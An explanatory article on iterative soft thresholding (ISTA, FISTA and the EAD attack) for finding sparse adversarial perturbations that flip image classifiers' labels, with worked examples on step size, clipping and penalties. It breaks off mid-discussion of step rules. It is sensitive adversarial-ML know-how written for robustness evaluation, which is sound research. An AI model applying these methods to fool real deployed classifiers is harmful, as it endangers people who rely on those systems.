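# Iterative soft thresholding for sparse adversarial examples: step size, penalty strength, convergence and stopping

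## What is a sparse adversarial example, and how is finding one an optimisation problem?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a trained classifier gives it a different label. It is sparse when the change affects only a few of the input's values. Researchers build such examples mainly to measure how easily a classifier fails. One family of methods alternates between a gradient step, which moves the image towards the wrong label, and soft thresholding, which shrinks every change towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers used soft thresholding to clean noisy signals and select variables before it was used in attacks, and many of the arguments for it come from their work.

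### Scores, margins and access

An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. A last operation, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If a picture of a cat scores 5.0 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "ship", the softmax gives about 85%, 14% and 1%.

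The margin is the gap in scores that an attack still has to close. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label t, and the margin is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t. Here it is 1.8 if the target is "dog" and 4.5 if it is "ship". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so its margin is the true label's score minus the highest other score, which here is 1.8. In both cases, the attack has succeeded once the margin is below zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the closest result.

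Most work on these methods assumes white-box access, where the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient of any score with respect to every input value. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) defend this assumption in *σ-zero* as a worst-case test. It is also less artificial than it sounds, because, as Carlini and Wagner point out, an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it and transfer the result to the original.

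### Four sizes of a perturbation

Let x₀ be the original image, with every value scaled between 0 and 1. The perturbation δ is the changed image minus x₀. Researchers measure the size of δ in four ways. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed values, the ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change.

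Take a perturbation that raises one value by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone, and set it beside one that moves a hundred values by 0.05 each:

| | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, by 0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A hundred values, by 0.05 each | 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

By Euclidean length the two are equal. By ℓ∞ the dense one is eight times smaller, and by ℓ0 it is fifty times larger.

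Published ℓ0 figures are not always comparable, because a colour pixel holds three values and some papers count pixels while others count values. Carlini and Wagner, and Zhong and Liu (2024) in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel once if any of its colours changes. Cinà and colleagues let their attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, alter each of the 3,072 values independently, so a count of 30 in their results could mean anything from 10 to 30 changed pixels.

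### Why evaluators want sparse attacks

Most attacks minimise the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size and produce dense changes too faint to see, as *SparseFool* (2018) notes. Sparse changes affect few pixels but are often easy to see. They also correspond to different physical failures. Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the ℓ0 attack as a test of vulnerability to failed pixels or large local changes. A sparse perturbation also gives some indication of which inputs a decision depends on.

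The practical reason to study sparse attacks is that robustness to dense changes carries over badly to them. The most direct evidence comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which tested nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. Its new attack, which could set 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any value, reduced their accuracy to between 3.1% and 11.8%. For comparison, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, by Pintor, Roli and colleagues, used a different CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which keeps 59.5% accuracy when an attacker may change every value by up to 8/255. Two networks trained against sparse attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy on the 20-pixel test. Training can therefore reduce the weakness to sparse attacks, but training against dense attacks leaves most of it in place, and a dense test would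 not show it.

All such accuracies are upper bounds on robustness, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. The standard cautionary example is defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on 100% of the images. An evaluator therefore needs an attack that solves the underlying search problem well.

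### The problem an attacker would like to solve

For a targeted attack the wanted perturbation is the solution of

minimise size(δ), subject to: the label of x₀ + δ is t, and every value of x₀ + δ lies in [0, 1].

The second condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image, and clipping usually enforces it. The label condition is harder to handle because the scores are highly non-linear functions of the input. The set of images with label t is also not convex, so two perturbations can each succeed while their average fails. A gradient-based search can therefore settle on a perturbation that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller one exists.

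Measuring size with ℓ0 adds a second difficulty, because the attacker now has to pick a set of pixels, and a 32 × 32 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ different sets of 20. The gradient doesn't help with the choice, since shrinking a change from 0.3 to 0.001 leaves the count the same, and the count drops by one only when the change reaches zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) lists the exponential search and the discontinuity among its reasons for avoiding ℓ0. Minimising ℓ0 is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) discuss the same problem in statistics and regard approximate methods as necessary unless there are very few variables, for example fewer than 30.

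### Two replacements: a weighted sum or a budget

Attack designers get round the label condition by replacing it with an attack loss f, a function of the image that is low when the attack has succeeded. They then combine f and the size in one of two ways. The penalised form adds them up:

minimise size(δ) + c · f(x₀ + δ), with x₀ + δ in [0, 1].

The loss weight c sets how much extra perturbation the attack accepts for a given drop in loss. The budgeted form instead fixes a maximum size ε and minimises f(x₀ + δ) subject to size(δ) ≤ ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats lowering the loss and keeping the perturbation small as a trade-off, and sorts attacks into those that minimise the loss within a fixed budget and those that look for the smallest successful perturbation. With the second kind, a successful perturbation of 12 pixels also counts as a success at every larger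 budget, so a single run yields the accuracy at all of them, an advantage that Pintor and colleagues stress. Iterative soft thresholding normally works on the penalised form.

The set of perturbations allowed by an ℓ0 budget is not convex. If the budget is 20 pixels and two perturbations each change 20, with none in common, their average changes 40 and exceeds the budget. The set allowed by an ℓ1 budget is convex, so the average of any two perturbations in it also stays within the budget.

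The choice of f matters more than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found a factor of three between the best and the worst in the quality of the adversarial examples. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier work had mostly recommended. Their explanation for the failure of some candidates concerns the softmax. On the way from the original image to an adversarial one, the target's score rises almost in a straight line, so its probability stays flat near the start and then climbs steeply. A loss built on that probability needs an enormous c to get the search moving (one candidate needed a million on average), and the same c then makes the later steps far too greedy. A loss built on the scores avoids this. With Z_j for the score of label j, the version they settled on for a targeted attack is

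f(x) = max( max over j ≠ t of Z_j(x) − Z_t(x), −κ ).

The inner expression is the margin, and the outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below −κ. The confidence κ ≥ 0 is the lead that the target must reach before the loss stops falling. Suppose an attack on the cat picture has moved the scores to 3.0 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog", the target. The margin is −1. With κ = 0, the loss is already at its minimum of zero, so its gradient vanishes and only the size term still affects the image. With κ = 2, the loss is −1, and its gradient continues to change the image until "dog" leads by 2. An untargeted attack uses the same formula with the untargeted margin.

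A toy case shows the effect of c. Suppose a single value controls the margin, which starts at 1 and falls by 5 for every unit of change δ, and take κ = 0. The attacker minimises |δ| + c · max(1 − 5δ, 0). Until the margin reaches 0, each unit of δ adds 1 to the first term and subtracts 5c from the second. The best choice is therefore δ = 0 for c below 0.2, and δ = 0.2, just enough to reach the boundary, for any c above 0.2. This critical weight depends on how steeply the margin falls, which differs from image to image, so penalised attacks need c tuned separately for each one. Too large a c does no harm in the toy case, but in real networks it makes gradient descent reduce the loss quickly while doing little to keep the perturbation small. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded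 but with larger perturbations than necessary.

### Why an ℓ1 penalty produces exact zeros

Carlini and Wagner's main attack penalises the squared ℓ2 size. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, kept their loss and added an ℓ1 term, which gives the elastic-net objective:

minimise c · f(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with x₀ + δ in [0, 1].

Here ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 size, ‖δ‖₂² is the squared ℓ2 size, and β is the weight on the ℓ1 term. Setting β to zero gives the Carlini–Wagner objective. The ℓ1 term is a convex substitute for the number of changed pixels, and the one-variable case shows why it can work as one.

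Suppose the attack loss for one change δ is ½(δ − 0.3)², which is smallest at δ = 0.3. Adding an ℓ1 penalty λ|δ| with λ = 0.5 moves the minimum to exactly zero, because the slope of the total is δ − 0.3 + 0.5 > 0 at any positive δ and δ − 0.3 − 0.5 < 0 at any negative δ. With a squared penalty (λ/2)δ² instead, the minimum is at 0.3/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 0.5, 0.03 for λ = 9 and 0.003 for λ = 99, but is not zero for any finite λ. Mairal and colleagues compare the penalties to forces, with the ℓ1 penalty pulling δ towards zero at constant strength λ and the squared penalty pulling more weakly as δ shrinks.

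The same reasoning applies to a whole image. At a solution, a value stays unchanged if changing it slightly would reduce the rest of the objective by no more than λ per unit of change. It changes only if the reduction would be larger. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and falls by 5 per unit increase in one value and by 2 per unit increase in another. The smallest change in ℓ1 norm that reaches the boundary raises the first value by 0.2 and leaves the second alone. The smallest in ℓ2 norm raises the first by about 0.17 and the second by about 0.07. Over thousands of values, minimising the ℓ2 norm spreads the change in the same way and gives a dense perturbation.

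The ℓ1 size is only a stand-in for the number of changed values. If the first value is already 0.9, the box lets it rise by only 0.1, and the second must rise by 0.25 to compensate, so the solution changes both. A small ℓ1 size also doesn't imply few changes, since a hundred changes of 0.01 have the same ℓ1 size as one change of 1. Zhong and Liu cite work by Jiang and co-authors, who found non-sparse perturbations within ℓ1 budgets that fooled networks where a sparser attack had failed. The ℓ1 penalty is still useful because it tends to produce zeros and is a function that an algorithm can handle.

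### Why ordinary gradient steps miss the zeros

The true minimum in the one-variable example is at zero, but plain gradient descent does not find it. The function |δ| has slope −1 below zero and +1 above it, with a kink at zero. If δ starts at 0.3, with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, it falls steadily to 0.015 after eight steps, overshoots to −0.006 on the ninth and jumps back to 0.074 on the tenth. Three steps later it is within a hundred-thousandth of zero, but the next step moves it to 0.08. Smaller steps narrow the band in which δ wanders, but it would still hit zero exactly only by coincidence. Duchi and Singer, in *Efficient Learning using Forward-Backward Splitting*, describe this as a common problem of such methods, whose iterates are very rarely at the kinks even though the minimum often is. *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* (2008) likewise notes that the plain method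 does not produce sparse weights during training.

This is a serious problem for an attack, because changing every value in an image by a ten-thousandth gives the perturbation the largest possible ℓ0 size. Chen and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to minimise the elastic-net objective with Carlini and Wagner's technique, which replaces each pixel with a smooth function of a new variable and then runs ordinary gradient descent. The resulting examples barely changed when β changed, which they attributed to the method being inefficient on functions with kinks.

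Smoothing out the kink does not produce exact zeros either. Cinà and colleagues replace the count of changed values with a sum of terms δ²/(δ² + σ), where σ = 0.001. This roughly imitates counting, since a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Close to zero, however, each term behaves like a squared penalty and its gradient shrinks, so the search leaves many values tiny but not zero, and the attack needs a separate operation to delete everything below a cut-off. Soft thresholding keeps the kink. It applies the gradient step only to the smooth part of the objective and handles |δ| exactly, through a small minimisation with a known solution.

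## How does one iteration of soft thresholding work?

Each iteration computes a new perturbation from the current one. The objective has two parts. The first, g(δ), is the part whose gradient the attacker can compute. It equals c · f(x₀ + δ), plus ‖δ‖₂² if the attack also penalises the squared ℓ2 size. The second is λ‖δ‖₁, where the penalty weight λ is the amount each unit of change adds to the objective. The iteration replaces g with a simple approximation, leaves the ℓ1 term unchanged, and minimises the sum of the two.

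### Deriving the step

Let δₖ be the perturbation after k iterations and ∇g the gradient of g at δₖ, which lists the slope of g for every input value. Close to δₖ,

g(δ) ≈ g(δₖ) + ∇g · (δ − δₖ).

This linear approximation is no use on its own. Wherever a slope is steeper than λ, the approximation plus the penalty keeps falling for ever as the change grows, so it has no minimum. An extra quadratic term solves this by making distance from δₖ costly. The next perturbation is the one that minimises

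∇g · (δ − δₖ) + (1/2α)‖δ − δₖ‖₂² + λ‖δ‖₁.

The step size α controls how far the perturbation moves. A small α penalises distance from δₖ more heavily, which keeps the new perturbation in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. Beck and Teboulle (2009) point out in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* that ordinary gradient descent minimises the same expression without the ℓ1 term. Without that term, the minimum is at v = δₖ − α∇g, the usual gradient step.

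The point v is still useful once the ℓ1 term is back. Completing the square, multiplying by α and dropping everything that does not depend on δ leaves

½‖δ − v‖₂² + αλ‖δ‖₁.

Both terms are sums over the input values, and nothing in them involves two values at once. For a CIFAR-10 image, a problem with 3,072 unknowns therefore splits into 3,072 problems with one unknown each. With d for the new change to one value, v for the point that the gradient step reached there, and τ = αλ, each of them is

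minimise ½(d − v)² + τ|d|.

If d is positive, the slope of this function is d − v + τ. The slope is zero at d = v − τ, which is a positive number only if v is larger than τ. By the same argument, a negative solution must be d = v + τ, and it exists only if v is below −τ. When v lies between −τ and τ, the function rises in both directions from zero, so zero is the minimum. The solution is therefore

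S(v) = v − τ if v > τ,  
S(v) = 0 if −τ ≤ v ≤ τ,  
S(v) = v + τ if v < −τ.

This is soft thresholding. With a threshold of 0.05, it turns 0.30 into 0.25, −0.20 into −0.15, and 0.03 into 0. The complete iteration is

δₖ₊₁ = S(δₖ − α∇g), with threshold αλ.

The proximal operator of a function h maps a point v to the point u that minimises ½‖u − v‖₂² + h(u), a compromise between staying close to v and making h small. Soft thresholding is the proximal operator of the ℓ1 norm multiplied by τ. If h is instead the squared ℓ2 norm multiplied by τ, the operator divides every value by 1 + 2τ, which shrinks nonzero values but never makes them zero. A proximal gradient method takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, then applies the proximal operator of the other part. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, derive the update for an attack loss this way and substitute the operators for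 several norms.

The one-variable example from the previous section shows how soft thresholding differs from plain gradient descent. The loss was ½(δ − 0.3)², with λ = 0.5, a step size of α = 0.1 and a start at 0.3. Plain gradient descent overshot zero on the ninth step and never settled. Soft thresholding takes the same first eight steps, to 0.015, because subtracting αλ from a positive value is the same as taking a gradient step on the penalty. On the ninth step, the gradient step on the loss alone gives 0.044, which is below the threshold of αλ = 0.05, so the new value is exactly zero. The next gradient step gives 0.03, which thresholding sets back to zero, and the value stays at zero from then on.

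The gradient step moves a value from zero to −α times the slope of g for that value. Soft thresholding then returns it to zero unless its size exceeds αλ. The step size cancels, so the value changes if its slope is larger than λ in size and stays at zero otherwise. A nonzero value stops changing when its slope has size λ and the opposite sign to the value. These are the previous section's conditions for a solution, so a perturbation that the iteration leaves unchanged satisfies them for every value.

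The derivation assumes that g has a gradient everywhere, which is not quite true of an attack. The hinge has a kink where the margin reaches −κ, and the margin has one wherever the highest-scoring rival label changes. Matyasko and Chau avoid the hinge's kink by using the logistic loss log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. Chen and colleagues use whatever gradient the network returns.

### An example with four pixels

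In this example, an image has four pixels, each starting at 0.5, and the attack loss is max(0.98 − w · δ, 0) with w = (4, 2, 1, 0.5). The margin starts at 0.98, and raising the first pixel by one unit would lower it by 4, the second by 2, and so on. With c = 1, α = 0.01, λ = 1.5 and no ℓ2 term, the threshold αλ is 0.015.

As long as the margin is positive, the gradient is −w and every iteration makes the same moves:

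| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the margin per unit (w) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Move in the gradient step (αw) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Net growth per iteration | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Total change after 9 iterations | 0.225 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 2 have slopes above 1.5, so part of each gradient step remains after shrinkage. The steps for pixels 3 and 4 are smaller than the threshold, so each iteration resets both changes to zero before the next gradient step, and they do not build up over time.

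Each iteration lowers the margin by 4 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.11. The margin is 0.10 after eight iterations and −0.01 after nine, so the label flips at the ninth. The perturbation is then δ = (0.225, 0.045, 0, 0), with an ℓ1 size of 0.27. Gradient descent on the attack loss alone would flip the label in five iterations but change all four pixels, by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, for an ℓ1 size of 0.375.

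### Keeping the pixels in range

The steps so far can move a pixel outside the interval from 0 to 1. The simplest remedy is to shrink first and then clip, setting any pixel above 1 to 1 and any pixel below 0 to 0. The result is still the exact minimiser within that interval, although correcting the output of an exact minimisation usually makes it inexact.

Clipping S(v) to the allowed interval gives the constrained minimizer because the box constraint, like the penalty, applies to each pixel separately. For a pixel with original value x₀, the change d must lie between −x₀ and 1 − x₀. The function ½(d − v)² + τ|d| falls until d reaches S(v) and rises afterwards. If S(v) is inside the interval, it minimizes the function. If S(v) is above 1 − x₀, the function falls across the whole interval, so the best allowed value is 1 − x₀, which is the value clipping gives. The same holds at the lower end.

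The order of shrinking and clipping matters. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.9, the gradient step proposes a change of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.05. Shrinking first gives a change of 0.25, which clipping reduces to 0.1, so the pixel ends at 1. Clipping first gives a change of 0.1, which shrinking reduces to 0.05, so the pixel ends at 0.95. Shrinking first gives the lower value of ½(d − 0.3)² + 0.05|d|, where d is the final change: 0.025, compared with 0.034 for clipping first.

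Chen and colleagues combine both operations in one rule for the new pixel value. If z is the pixel value after the gradient step and β the threshold, the rule is

min(z − β, 1) if z − x₀ > β,  
x₀ if |z − x₀| ≤ β,  
max(z + β, 0) if z − x₀ < −β.

Only one end of the range needs checking in each case, because a pixel that has moved up from x₀ cannot be below 0. The clip also leaves unchanged pixels alone, because x₀ is always in range, so it does not reduce sparsity. To prove the rule optimal, Chen and colleagues write the box as a penalty that is zero inside the range and infinite outside, which makes the whole rule a single proximal operator. Beck and Teboulle remark that their results extend to convex constraints, but that the inner minimisation may become computationally demanding unless the allowed set is very simple, as a box is.

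The argument depends on the penalty splitting into one term per pixel. Matyasko and Chau's attack also applies a proximal operator and then clips, but it offers the Euclidean length and the largest change to any pixel as alternative penalties. Neither splits this way, so clipping one pixel changes how much the others should shrink, and clipping afterwards only approximates the joint solution.

### ISTA and FISTA

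The iteration was developed well before adversarial examples were studied. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004) introduced it in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* to recover a signal from indirect measurements, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. They minimise the squared mismatch between the measured data and a blurred version of the reconstruction, plus a penalty on the reconstruction's coefficients. They were mainly interested in images with few large wavelet coefficients (a wavelet is a small, localised wave pattern). They also mention objects that are sparse in their pixels, such as scattered stars on a flat background, and a sparse perturbation has this same kind of sparsity.

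In the problem Daubechies and colleagues studied, blurring mixes the unknown coefficients, so they can't be solved for one at a time. Daubechies and colleagues therefore replaced the original objective with a surrogate, which adds the squared distance between the candidate and the previous iterate and subtracts the squared distance between the blurred versions of the two. They scaled the problem so that blurring always shortens a vector. The subtracted term is therefore never larger than the added one, and both are zero at the previous iterate, so the surrogate is never below the original objective and equals it at that iterate. The subtraction also cancels the term that mixes the coefficients, which leaves a separate small problem for each coefficient.

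This gives the same step as the derivation above. The squared mismatch is quadratic, so subtracting the squared distance between the blurred versions leaves its linear approximation. The remaining squared distance is the quadratic term with α = ½, so the threshold in their formula is half the penalty weight.

Daubechies and colleagues acknowledge that Figueiredo and Nowak independently arrived at essentially the same algorithm from a statistical starting point. Beck and Teboulle trace the general scheme back to work by Bruck and by Passty in the late 1970s. The algorithm is now usually called ISTA, for iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm.

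ISTA is simple but slow. Beck and Teboulle's faster version, FISTA, adds momentum by adapting a method that Nesterov published in 1983 for smooth functions. It applies the same gradient step and the same shrinkage, but starts each iteration from a point y that lies a little beyond the latest iterate, in the direction of the last move:

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

The numbers tₖ start at t₁ = 1 and follow tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2, which gives 1, 1.62, 2.19, 2.75 and so on. The fraction that multiplies the previous move is therefore 0, then 0.28, then 0.43, and it approaches 1. The extra work is negligible because each iteration still needs only one gradient.

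Beck and Teboulle tested ISTA and FISTA on a blurred, noisy photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. FISTA brought the objective down to 0.240 in 100 iterations, while ISTA was still at 0.245 after 1,000. Borgerding and Schniter compared the two on 1,000 random problems with 500 unknowns and 250 measurements in *Onsager-Corrected Deep Learning for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems* (2016), and FISTA needed roughly a tenth as many iterations as ISTA. All of these problems are convex, and Beck and Teboulle's proof that FISTA has a faster convergence rate also assumes convexity. An attack loss is not convex, so neither the proof nor the experiments establish a similar gain for attacks.

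### EAD line by line

EAD is FISTA applied to the elastic-net objective of the previous section, with the clip built into the shrinkage. Here x is the image and not the perturbation, g(x) is c · f(x) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², and S_β is the shrink-and-clip rule given earlier:

```
set x and y to the original image x0
for k = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    x_new = S_β(y − α_k ∇g(y))
    y = x_new + (x_new − x) · k/(k + 3)
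    x = x_new
return the best successful x found
```

The first line starts the search at the original image, where the perturbation is zero. The squared ℓ2 term has zero gradient there, so the attack loss alone determines which pixels change first.

The first line inside the loop takes most of the computation, because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to get the gradient of f. The squared term adds 2(y − x₀) to this gradient. At EAD's initial step size of 0.01, this term shrinks every existing change by 2% per iteration. Only S_β sets changes to exactly zero. It subtracts β, whereas the derivation above would subtract α_kβ. Shrinking and clipping take a few operations per input value. Matyasko and Chau describe this extra computation as negligible, because a network has far more parameters than an image has values.

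The second line in the loop adds momentum. Its factor, k/(k + 3), is a simplified form of Beck and Teboulle's (tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁. They prove that tₖ is at least (k + 1)/2, and setting tₖ equal to this bound gives (k − 1)/(k + 2). EAD counts iterations from 0 instead of 1, so its factor is k/(k + 3). Borgerding and Schniter use the same sequence with yet another starting index. The factor is 0 in the first iteration, so momentum has no effect there. It rises to 0.25 and 0.4 in the next two iterations, 0.77 at k = 10 and 0.97 at k = 100, when the search carries forward almost all of its last move.

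Momentum can make the extrapolated image y differ from the original x₀ at pixels where x does not. If a pixel of x has just returned to its original value, its last move was towards x₀, and y continues past x₀ to the other side. The extrapolated image can also leave the range from 0 to 1, because the algorithm does not clip it. Neither effect damages the output, because EAD uses y only as the point at which to compute the next gradient. It tests and returns only the images x, which have been shrunk and clipped.

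During the loop, EAD counts an image as a success if the network gives it the target label. The last line picks the success with the smallest distortion. One run has 1,000 iterations by default, and an outer search does nine runs with different values of c, so attacking one image takes 9,000 gradient computations.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the same iteration to a nearly identical objective to explain a classifier's decisions rather than attack it. The method finds a small set of features that must be absent for the classifier to keep its decision. For one handwritten 3, it found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would have changed the label to 5.

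### The test against the change of variables

To measure how much the shrinkage step contributes, Chen and colleagues compared EAD with a version that uses Carlini and Wagner's change of variables. This version sets each pixel to (1 + tanh w)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping. Adam, a standard gradient method, then adjusts w. This version cannot use soft thresholding because the tanh sits inside the ℓ1 term, so the small minimisation no longer has a simple solution.

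Both versions attacked 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, and both succeeded every time. The average ℓ1 sizes were:

| β | Change of variables | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 22.63 |
| 0.00001 | 22.66 | 22.60 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 20.98 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 17.40 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 13.56 |

In the first row, which has no ℓ1 term, the two versions find perturbations of almost the same size, so EAD does not start with an advantage. As β rises to 0.01, the ℓ1 size falls by 40% with shrinkage and by less than 1% without it. Chen and colleagues also found that β had little effect when they replaced Adam with three other gradient methods. As EAD's ℓ1 size falls, its average ℓ2 size rises from 1.95 to 2.40 and its largest single change from 0.51 to 0.85, as one would expect if the attack concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

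The comparison is uneven, however, because EAD subtracts β instead of α_kβ. With a step size of 0.01 or less, β therefore acts like an ℓ1 weight of at least 100β. In the last row, the penalty's effective gradient on each changed pixel has a magnitude of at least 1 in EAD, but only 0.01 in the other version. A typical change in the other version's MNIST examples is about 0.07, where the squared ℓ2 term already has a gradient of magnitude 0.14, so an additional 0.01 would make little difference with any optimiser.

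The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Typical changes there are about ten times smaller, so a pull of 0.01 is comparable to that of the squared term. The average ℓ1 size under the change of variables does respond to β, falling from 13.62 to 11.51, while EAD's falls from 13.39 to 8.11. Some of the gap on both datasets probably comes from the penalty's strength rather than from how the two versions handle the kink. A fairer test would give both versions the same effective weight and count the changed pixels. Chen and colleagues' comparison reports ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes but not ℓ0, so it does not measure sparsity directly.

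## How should the step size be chosen?

The step size α affects whether the search converges and how fast, but it doesn't change the fixed points, because α cancels out of the conditions for a solution. This is true only if the threshold is αλ, so it doesn't hold for EAD, whose threshold doesn't change with the step size.

### The 1/L rule

For a smooth g, optimisation theory gives an upper limit on α. Suppose that for any two perturbations a and b,

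‖∇g(a) − ∇g(b)‖₂ ≤ L‖a − b‖₂.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. It bounds the curvature of g, and the classical rule is to keep α at or below 1/L.

The reason is that a function whose gradient changes no faster than L can't rise above a certain parabola:

g(δ) ≤ g(δₖ) + ∇g · (δ − δₖ) + (L/2)‖δ − δₖ‖₂².

Each iteration minimises the same expression, with 1/α in place of L, plus the penalty. If 1/α is at least L, this sum is never below the true objective and equals it at δₖ, so minimising it cannot increase the objective.

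The one-variable example shows what happens with larger steps. The loss is again ½(δ − 0.3)², whose curvature is 1, so L = 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 the minimum is at 0.2. Starting from 0.3, the iteration gives:

| α | First five values |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.290, 0.281, 0.273, 0.266, 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 0.120, 0.264, 0.149, 0.241, 0.167 |
| 2.5 | 0.050, 0.425, 0, 0.5, 0 |

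A step of 0.1 converges, but slowly, and a step of 1/L reaches the minimum in one iteration. At 1.8, the value overshoots the minimum at every iteration, but by less each time. At 2.5, which is above 2/L, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. In an attack, a pixel like this would enter or leave the support at every iteration, so the final ℓ0 size would depend on when the search stopped.

### Why L is little help with a deep network

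The only part of L that is easy to find is the curvature of the squared ℓ2 term in EAD's objective, which is exactly 2, so α should never exceed 0.5. The rest of L comes from the attack loss. Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, so their scores are piecewise linear in the input. The gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the borders between pieces, so no finite L exists. For networks with smooth units, L is finite, but the bounds that are easy to compute multiply the most that each layer can stretch a distance. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, even if no real pair of images is stretched nearly that much. A step size based on such a bound would barely move the image.

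L can be large even when the margin m is linear in the perturbation. The logistic loss log(1 + eᵐ), which Matyasko and Chau use, has a curvature in m of at most ¼, so L is then a quarter of the squared length of the margin's gradient. The safe step therefore shrinks as the network becomes more sensitive to its input. For the four-pixel image of the previous section, with slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, L is 5.3 and the limit on α is 0.19. If the gradient has length 50, L is 625 and the limit falls to 0.0016.

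L also grows in proportion to the loss weight c, which varies widely in penalised attacks. Chen and colleagues start c at 0.001. Two third-party versions of EAD, one in the attack library torchattacks and one that Araujo (2019) wrote for the library advertorch, multiply c by ten after each failed run until one succeeds. After eight failures, c would be 100,000 and the attack loss's contribution to L would have grown by a factor of 10⁸. Yet every run starts with the same step of 0.01, which satisfies the classical rule only if L is at most 100. The instructions for IBM's *EAD-Attack*, the code released with the paper, suggest saving time by doing a single run with a large, fixed c, which makes the rule harder to satisfy.

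The hinge loss also causes a problem because its gradient drops abruptly to zero once the label has flipped. In the four-pixel example, with α = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.015, the label flips at the ninth iteration. The tenth has no gradient from the attack loss, so it only shrinks the two changes, and the label flips back. The eleventh grows them again. This cycling helps by moving part of the change from pixel 2 to the more effective pixel 1. At iteration 18 the attack succeeds by changing pixel 1 alone by 0.25, slightly more than the 0.245 needed to reach the boundary. But the search never settles, because pixel 1 keeps moving forward by 0.025 or back by 0.015. A step size of 0.001 makes these moves ten times smaller but takes 90 iterations to first reach the boundary.

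### Measuring curvature during the search

The step size only has to suit the curvature between the current perturbation and the next one, which can be measured during the search. A single L for the whole image space is therefore unnecessary.

Backtracking line search does this by trial and error:

1. Choose a trial α and compute the candidate δ⁺ = S(δₖ − α∇g), with threshold αλ.
2. Check whether g(δ⁺) ≤ g(δₖ) + ∇g · (δ⁺ − δₖ) + (1/2α)‖δ⁺ − δₖ‖₂².
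3. If so, accept the candidate. If not, halve α and compute a new one.

The search checks the parabola inequality only at the candidate point, with 1/α in place of L. If the inequality holds, the step does not increase the objective. In the one-variable example, starting from zero with α = 4, the candidates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The search rejects the first two and accepts the third, at α = 1, and does not require L. Beck and Teboulle give backtracking versions of both ISTA and FISTA in which the step size never increases.

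Each check requires one forward pass through the network, but no backward pass. The hinge loss causes a bigger problem, because the steps that pass the check get smaller as the search nears the boundary. At iteration 16 of the four-pixel example, pixel 1 has changed by 0.24, pixel 2 is back at zero, and the margin is 0.02. A full step would overshoot the boundary by 0.09, but the check allows only 0.0325. Two halvings bring α down to 0.0025, and pixel 1 moves to 0.246. That is an improvement, but if the step size can't grow again, the search may stall before it has removed the less effective pixels. A smooth loss such as the logistic avoids the hinge's kink, but not the kinks inside the network.

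The Barzilai–Borwein step, named after the two mathematicians who proposed it in 1988, needs no trial steps. It compares the last two iterates. With s for the change in the perturbation and y for the change in the gradient,

α = (s · s)/(s · y).

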